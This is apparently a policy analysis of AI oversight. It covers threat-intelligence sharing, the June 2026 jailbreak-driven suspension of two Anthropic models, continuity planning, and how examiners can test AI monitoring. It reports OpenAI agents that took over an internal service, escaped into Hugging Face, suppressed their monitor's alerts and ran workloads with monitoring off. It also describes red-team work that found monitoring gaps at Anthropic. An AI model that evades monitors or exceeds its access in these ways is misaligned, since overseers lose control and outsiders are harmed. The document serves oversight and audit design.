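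Her fusion centre would give companies intelligence to help them design tests and filters, and give agencies prompt reports of suspicious users, with unnecessary personal detail removed. The centre would need its own classified computers, legal authority and cleared staff on both sides, which she says existing bodies can't provide. On 5 June the president gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships on threat intelligence and related work, and she thought the centre could form part of that task.

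The chikungunya case shows what such a centre might add. Anthropic could ban the scientists, but it couldn't know whether intelligence agencies had other evidence about the military institute where they planned to work. Only someone who sees both Anthropic's evidence and the agencies' can tell whether a single grant application is routine or completes a pattern.

A direct exchange between cloud companies would probably work better against a hostile agent that moves between them within hours, because they would not have to wait for an official to declassify information. It would also help with users who divide a job among providers, since the companies could tell each other which accounts they suspect.

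These bodies could coexist, but a water company shouldn't have to work out which of four to call in an emergency. One telephone number, with staff who pass the report to the right place, would solve most of that problem. A small developer without security-cleared employees would also need a version of each warning that it is allowed to read.

### Why companies keep warnings to themselves

Secrecy keeps government agencies and AI companies from warning each other. Agencies fear that a detailed warning will expose an informant or an intercepted channel, and companies fear that details of an attack will teach others how to repeat it. Agencies have long separated the useful part of a report, such as a network address to block, from the part that reveals how they obtained the information. Companies can similarly share the signs of an attack without the prompts that produced it.

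Competition law is less of an obstacle than lawyers sometimes fear, at least when companies share warnings about hacking. Competitors that agree on which customers to refuse could look like a cartel. But US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise concerns, and a 2015 law exempted such exchanges from antitrust claims. Congress let that law lapse in October 2025 and then revived it only temporarily. The law was also written for signs of cyberattacks, so it is less certain to protect a warning about a suspicious biologist. Congress could broaden the exemption to cover specified AI threats, while excluding prices, product plans and ordinary customer lists.

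If one company mistakes an honest researcher for a spy and shares the account details in a warning, three companies may ban that person. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing the evidence along with the name, deleting old entries and requiring each recipient to make its own decision. The researcher should also be able to appeal.

Liability discourages companies from documenting incidents, since a frank report may help a victim sue. The best-tested remedy comes from aviation, where American pilots can report near misses to NASA instead of the regulator. The regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish honest mistakes. An equivalent for AI would send reports of near misses to a body that can't impose fines, and reports of serious harm to the regulator.

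Trust is the hardest of these problems to legislate for. Hersman writes that the way the government imposed controls on Anthropic in June seemed punitive and arbitrary, and that trust between officials and AI companies was low as a result. A company that saw a competitor lose its products over a weakness in its safeguards has less reason to report weaknesses in its own. Clearer rules on what officials may do with a report would probably help more than asking companies again to share information.

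### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Fable 5 is a version of the same model as Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision and called the jailbreak narrow and non-universal, meaning that it worked for some forbidden requests but did not bypass the model's restrictions in general.

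Anthropic's objection has merit, because nearly every model has similar narrow weaknesses, and UK AISI kept finding them in OpenAI's models. If one narrow jailbreak were enough to suspend a model, few frontier models would remain available. The government's best counterargument is that a narrow weakness matters more in a model that is unusually good at hacking. No public standard specified how much a jailbreak had to unlock before the government would intervene, so neither side could cite one to settle the dispute.

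Accounts differ about who lost access. Information Age's *Call to action* reports that the directive withdrew the models from all non-Americans, whereas Hersman writes that the government forced Anthropic to take them down. Both could be true if Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreign users from Americans and had to cut off everyone. Banning users by nationality was a poor way to address the problem, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal.

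Defenders lost access along with potential attackers. On 22 June, ten days into the suspension, the Five Eyes agencies urged organisations to use AI to strengthen their defences. Under the directive, organisations in four of the five countries couldn't use these two models to do so.

The government and Anthropic then reached an agreement, and access returned on 30 June or 1 July (sources differ on the date). Hersman describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went along. The models came back after 18 days, but customers could not have known on the first day how long an outage to plan for.

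### Keeping services running without the model

Eighteen days is a very long outage for an essential service. A promise of 99.9% availability allows for less than nine hours of downtime a year, so this suspension equals about 49 years of permitted downtime. Ordinary service contracts assume that outages come from broken machines that engineers can repair, so they help little when a government orders a working model offline.

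A customer's first protection is a fallback model that the same event won't remove. A company that used Fable 5 and kept Mythos 5 in reserve would have lost both. Using two American developers is better, but perhaps not by as much as it seems. Suppose each has a 2% chance per year of a long outage. If the outages are independent, the chance of losing both at once is at most:

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

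If half of each developer's risk comes from government orders that affect both, the chance of losing both rises to about 1%, roughly 25 times what it would be if the risks were independent. A foreign customer could avoid most of this shared risk by keeping an open-weight model on its own machines. That model may be weaker, so the customer has to decide in advance which tasks the model can handle and which will go back to people following a written procedure.

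Developers and governments can also make a shutdown less abrupt by carrying it out in stages:

1. Block the dangerous kind of request, such as advanced hacking, for everyone.
2. Limit the model to customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.
3. Give hospitals, utilities and similar customers a fixed period to switch to their fallback.
4. Turn the model off.

In June, the first two steps might have dealt with a narrow jailbreak while hospitals kept using the model to draft letters. The developer would need to know beforehand which customers run essential services, including those that reach the model through another company's product. If an agent is attacking someone, the operator should stop it within minutes instead of working through the steps. Shutting down the public service would not stop a thief who has the weights from running a stolen copy.

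Plans like these tend to fail the first time people use them, so customers should rehearse. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to test their response plans, train their teams and concentrate on rapid containment and recovery, according to Cyber Daily. New Zealand's NCSC, in *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, tells organisations to review their incident response and business continuity plans. A hospital, for example, could switch off its AI model on a quiet afternoon and time how long staff take to resume essential work. The exercise may also reveal tools that nobody knew depended on the model.

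The developer and officials should agree on the conditions for switching a model back on before an emergency, when neither is under pressure. The conditions would cover who decides, what evidence the developer has to provide and how soon officials must answer. For a jailbreak, the evidence might be that an independent tester tried to repeat it several hundred times in a row and failed every time. The tester should also try variations, since a fix that blocks only the exact wording is easy to get around. Customers whose work is essential and low-risk could then regain access first.

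Restoring a service too early can do more harm than a long outage. In July OpenAI rebuilt the internal service that its agents had taken over and resumed its hacking evaluations, but it had not dealt with the behaviour that broke the service. Four days later, the agents entered Hugging Face. Developers should therefore have to show that they have found and fixed the cause before they restore service. After a break-in, they should also have to replace exposed passwords, check the model against a trusted copy and confirm that the monitors work before any agent starts again.

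## Checking whether the monitoring works

In October, an OpenAI agent suppressed its monitor's alerts, so anyone relying on them would have thought nothing was wrong. A lack of alerts can mean that nothing harmful happened, or that something did and nobody saw it.

How much silence proves depends on how much the monitor normally catches. If it notices a share *s* of harmful acts, and each miss is independent, the chance that it misses all *n* acts in a month is:

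(1 − *s*)ⁿ

A monitor that detects half of harmful acts would miss four in a row about 6% of the time, so a month without alerts is reasonably compatible with as many as four harmful acts. A monitor that detects 10% would miss 28 in a row about 5% of the time. A company that doesn't know its monitor's detection rate, *s*, therefore learns very little from a month without alerts.

### What an examiner should ask for

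| Evidence | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A full list of models and workloads | What the monitoring ought to cover | It may omit runs that nobody registered |
| The share of activity monitored | Coverage | A high average can hide a gap in the riskiest work |
| Results on planted test cases | Detection rate | Staff may plant only the kinds of case they already catch |
| Time from alarm to action | Whether people respond before the harm is done | An average hides the slowest responses |
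| Alarms per reviewer | Whether people can read what they receive | Reviewers may close alarms without reading them |
| Incidents that outsiders found first | What the monitors missed in practice | Harm that stays inside the company has no outside witness |

The list comes first because a company can overlook a running model, as OpenAI did in July. An examiner can check the list against computing records. If a company's chips ran for 10 million hours last month and the listed workloads account for 9.2 million of them, the company has to explain the other 800,000.

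In November, OpenAI said its monitoring covered "most" internal and external deployment settings. An examiner would ask which settings are not monitored and what the models in them can access.

Some gaps in monitoring can't be seen from outside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. One caused the system to mislabel some agents' traffic, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic's coverage figure might have counted the mislabeled traffic as monitored.

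Planted cases are simulated harmful acts that an examiner inserts into ordinary activity to test whether the monitor detects them. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only cases that someone eventually noticed. An outside examiner should therefore design some of the cases and keep their timing from the reviewers. Using more cases also gives a more precise estimate of the detection rate. A monitor that catches 18 of 20 planted cases has a true detection rate anywhere from 68% to 99%, while catching 90 of 100 narrows the range to 82% to 95%.

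A company can use the incidents that outsiders find to estimate roughly how many nobody has found, the same way ecologists estimate fish populations. Suppose its monitors catch 30 incidents in a year and outsiders independently find ten, six of which the monitors had also caught. The monitors caught 60% of the outsiders' incidents, so their own 30 are perhaps 60% of a total of 50. Together the two groups found 34, which would leave 16 undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because incidents that outsiders notice easily are likely to be easy for the monitors to catch too.

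### Why 90% detection may stop only half of the harm

Suppose a company's monitor sees 80% of its agents' activity and flags 90% of the harmful acts within it. Reviewers get to 70% of those flags in time to prevent the harm. The share of harmful acts that the company stops is:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50

The company could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate while half of all harmful acts ran their course.

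| Improvement | Calculation | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 | 50% |
| Flag every harmful act the monitor sees | 0.8 × 1 × 0.7 | 56% |
| Monitor all activity | 1 × 0.9 × 0.7 | 63% |
| Review every flag in time | 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 | 72% |

Faster review helps most, even when the improvement is small, because review is the weakest of the three steps. Raising timely review by ten percentage points adds 7.2 points to the share stopped, while the same increase adds 6.3 points for coverage and 5.6 for detection.

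Making the detector more sensitive can cause the company to stop fewer harmful acts. If the detector flags 95% of the harmful acts it sees but raises twice as many alarms, and the same reviewers reach only 35% of those alarms in time, the company stops 27% of all harmful acts. Reviewers' workload therefore matters as much to an examiner as the detector's accuracy. If three reviewers on eight-hour shifts share 400 alarms a day, each alarm gets less than four minutes.

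The calculation also assumes that the three steps fail independently, which is doubtful for two reasons. OpenAI has seen agents launch workloads with monitoring turned off, so harmful acts may be concentrated in unmonitored activity. If half of them happen in the unmonitored 20%, the share stopped falls to about 32%. A large incident, when stopping harmful acts matters most, can also set off hundreds of alarms at once. If reviewers reach only 20% of the flags during such a surge, the company stops 14% of the harmful acts.

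Dependence can also help the company. Blatant acts are easier to flag, and reviewers look at the worst alarms first, so the company may stop more than half of the most serious acts. But timely review does not guarantee that the company will stop an act, as OpenAI's slow response to the September escape showed.

An examiner can avoid most of these assumptions by testing all the steps together. The examiner would spread 100 simulated harmful acts at random across all the workloads on the list, whether monitored or not, and count how many the company stops in time. If it stops 50, the true rate for acts like these is probably between 40% and 60%. The examiner should also add more simulated acts to the riskiest workloads, since a random spread would mostly test routine work.

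### Who could do the checking

| Method | Access | Independence | Expertise | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Potentially everything | Weak, since the auditors work for the company | High | Whatever the management or board grants |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Limited if the company chooses and pays | Varies, with few qualified firms | Usually none without a law |
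| Evaluators embedded in the company | Close to an employee's | Better if they can publish freely | High, but few people | Mostly publicity |
| Resident government examiners | Full, if a law provides it | Strong towards the company, weaker towards politicians | Hard to recruit | Potentially strong |
| Safety case | Depends on who reviews it | None of its own, since the company writes it | The company's own | Strong only if work can't continue without approval |

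A company may need several kinds of auditor. Internal auditors can check every week whether someone has left a workload off the monitoring list, which an outside auditor who visits once a year can't do. But their promotions depend on the people whose work they criticise.

Hired auditors have a milder version of the same problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The admission is persuasive because it doesn't flatter METR. It suggests that banning payments would not be enough, since an evaluator that takes no money still needs the company to give it access.

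### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026 by President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, combines internal and outside checks. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems.
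2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The structure is sensible and resembles what banks already do. If the internal team plays down a gap in monitoring, the external auditor may find it, and the board can overrule a manager who won't pay to close it.

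But the accord is only 308 words long, by the Associated Press' count. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord contains no penalties or detailed audit standards, names no auditors and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. A company could hire a firm to examine one model for a week and still claim to have kept its promise.

The White House announced deadlines on 3 December (CNA, 2026). By 31 December, the companies are to hire the auditor, form the internal team and announce a process for introducing controls. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Minimum standards for the controls are not due until that day, so the auditors will start up to a month before the standards they need are ready. They could use that month to help make the standards measurable, for example by requiring a full list of workloads and a set number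 of planted cases. If each company writes its own standards alone, a clean audit at one may mean much less than a clean audit at another.

### Auditors under state law

Illinois has gone further than the accord. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety-framework requirements, as Charnock and colleagues note. But a compliance audit is only as demanding as the rules it checks. If a company's framework promises to monitor "most" workloads, an auditor could confirm this without finding out what happens in the rest.

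California's AB 1405 creates a registry for auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom has accelerated the laws that set up the registry and create standards for auditors. A registry helps a company or regulator find an auditor and check its record, though being listed doesn't make a firm competent to test an AI monitor.

In November a four-person panel convened by Newsom recommended that California license auditors and revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or expertise. It also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Of all these reforms, assignment would do the most to reduce soft pressure, because an auditor who wrote a harsh report would not lose the next job for it. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the panel also wants developers to demonstrate that they can shut down a model in an emergency, and officials to be able to order a shutdown if a company refuses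 to act. The legislature would still have to turn these recommendations into law.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to that of its own risk staff. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting them, and Sam Altman then made a similar pledge for OpenAI. In October, an OpenAI spokesperson said contracts with outside assessors were still being finalised, according to the Associated Press.

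Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

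Anthropic gives evaluators one of three tiers of access, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report on those terms. A SecureBio report that Anthropic approved would therefore be weaker evidence than a METR report that Anthropic couldn't block.

These terms address several weaknesses in earlier reviews. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they had six days, couldn't query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues instead recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Evaluators would check whether monitors cover the agent activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harm and whether people review the flags properly. These are the three steps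 in the 50% example.

The arrangement has limits. Anthropic still chose the evaluator, and the team is small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. His firm sells security services, but a rough calculation supports his point. If each evaluator could study ten agent transcripts a day, the six would need about a month to read the roughly 1,300 from the July attack. They can do much more by choosing what to sample and running planted tests, as long as they don't have to rely on samples the company picked.

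Evaluators also cannot order repairs. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to answer for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government if that fails. The company would also publish which recommendations it accepts. These measures would make it harder to ignore a finding unnoticed, but a company under commercial pressure could still refuse to act on it.

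### Resident government examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper that circulated in November, proposes placing teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. Banks already have on-site government examiners, and nuclear plants have resident inspectors. The AI examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards while the models were being built. They would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

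Under the same plan, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several security and health agencies would publish a common hazard scale within six months. Each level would have required safeguards, as with nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. An examiner could then compare a company's monitoring with a public standard, whereas the White House Accord leaves the standard to the companies. For instance, a level might require a company to monitor every workload that can reach the internet and to stop 90% of planted attacks within an hour.

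The plan is less clear about enforcement. It proposes penalties for companies that conceal serious risks in AI for defence, but it doesn't specify whether an examiner could pause a training run. Without that power, a resident examiner with excellent access might still be unable to stop a company from continuing.

Staffing would be difficult too, because CAISSI could hardly keep teams at half a dozen companies on its present budget. Government examiners would not depend on a developer's goodwill for their next contract, but a president who wants a model released or held back for political reasons could pressure them. Fixed terms would reduce that risk.

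### Safety cases

In a safety case for a training run, the main claim might be that no agent can reach an outside system without staff stopping it within 30 minutes. The supporting claims would be that the monitors cover every agent in the run, that they flag nearly all escape attempts, and that someone with the authority to stop the run is always on duty. Each claim needs its own evidence, for example a workload list for the first, planted tests for the second and records of night-time drills for the third. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest claim instead of judging the company's safety as a whole.

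OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Its guidelines also include written dissents, approvals, audits and the ability to return to an earlier version, according to IT-Online's *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (2026).

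The written dissents may be the most useful of these. People who have spent weeks preparing an argument for safety tend to look for evidence that supports it, so someone else should be assigned to explain how the run could go wrong. An outside evaluator should see those dissents as well as the final safety case, because its authors' approval alone is weak evidence that the case is sound.

### Secrets, delay and the case for a law

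Developers worry that outside examiners will learn trade secrets, slow down their work and create legal trouble. The worry about trade secrets is reasonable, since someone with a desk in the building can overhear plans that have nothing to do with safety. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and the same worry may explain why. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally share such details when the stakes justify it.

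Other industries have dealt with this without keeping examiners out. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, screening of material before it leaves the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners already must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised.

Examinations take up engineers' and security staff's time. But OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so an examination that prevents one such incident could save time overall.

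The legal worry, that an evaluator's notes could end up in court, is harder to dismiss. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. When examinations are voluntary, a company that invites scrutiny takes on a risk that its competitors can avoid by refusing. A law requiring every large developer to accept examiners would remove that disadvantage.

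Many critics want such a law because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. David Robinson, who recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that audits must be mandatory and independent, because companies decide how far voluntary transparency goes. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which also favours compulsory audits, said in the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

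Such a law need not become outdated with each new model if it sets only procedures, such as access for examiners, a protected right to publish and a deadline for repairs.

Some company leaders now support legal duties too. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would require regular reviews by registered outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A finding that a company was stopping only half of its agents' harmful acts would probably not be enough to meet that test.

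Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei outlined a broader set of legal powers, including government authority to block models found unsafe. Blocking a model is a drastic response to weak monitoring, so officials may hesitate to do it. They would also need smaller remedies, such as ordering a company to hire more reviewers or to suspend one type of workload until it passes a new test.

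Anthropic's draft bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting. One national standard would spare companies from preparing for several audits. But if Congress replaced Illinois's annual audit with a weaker review, examiners could have less access than before.
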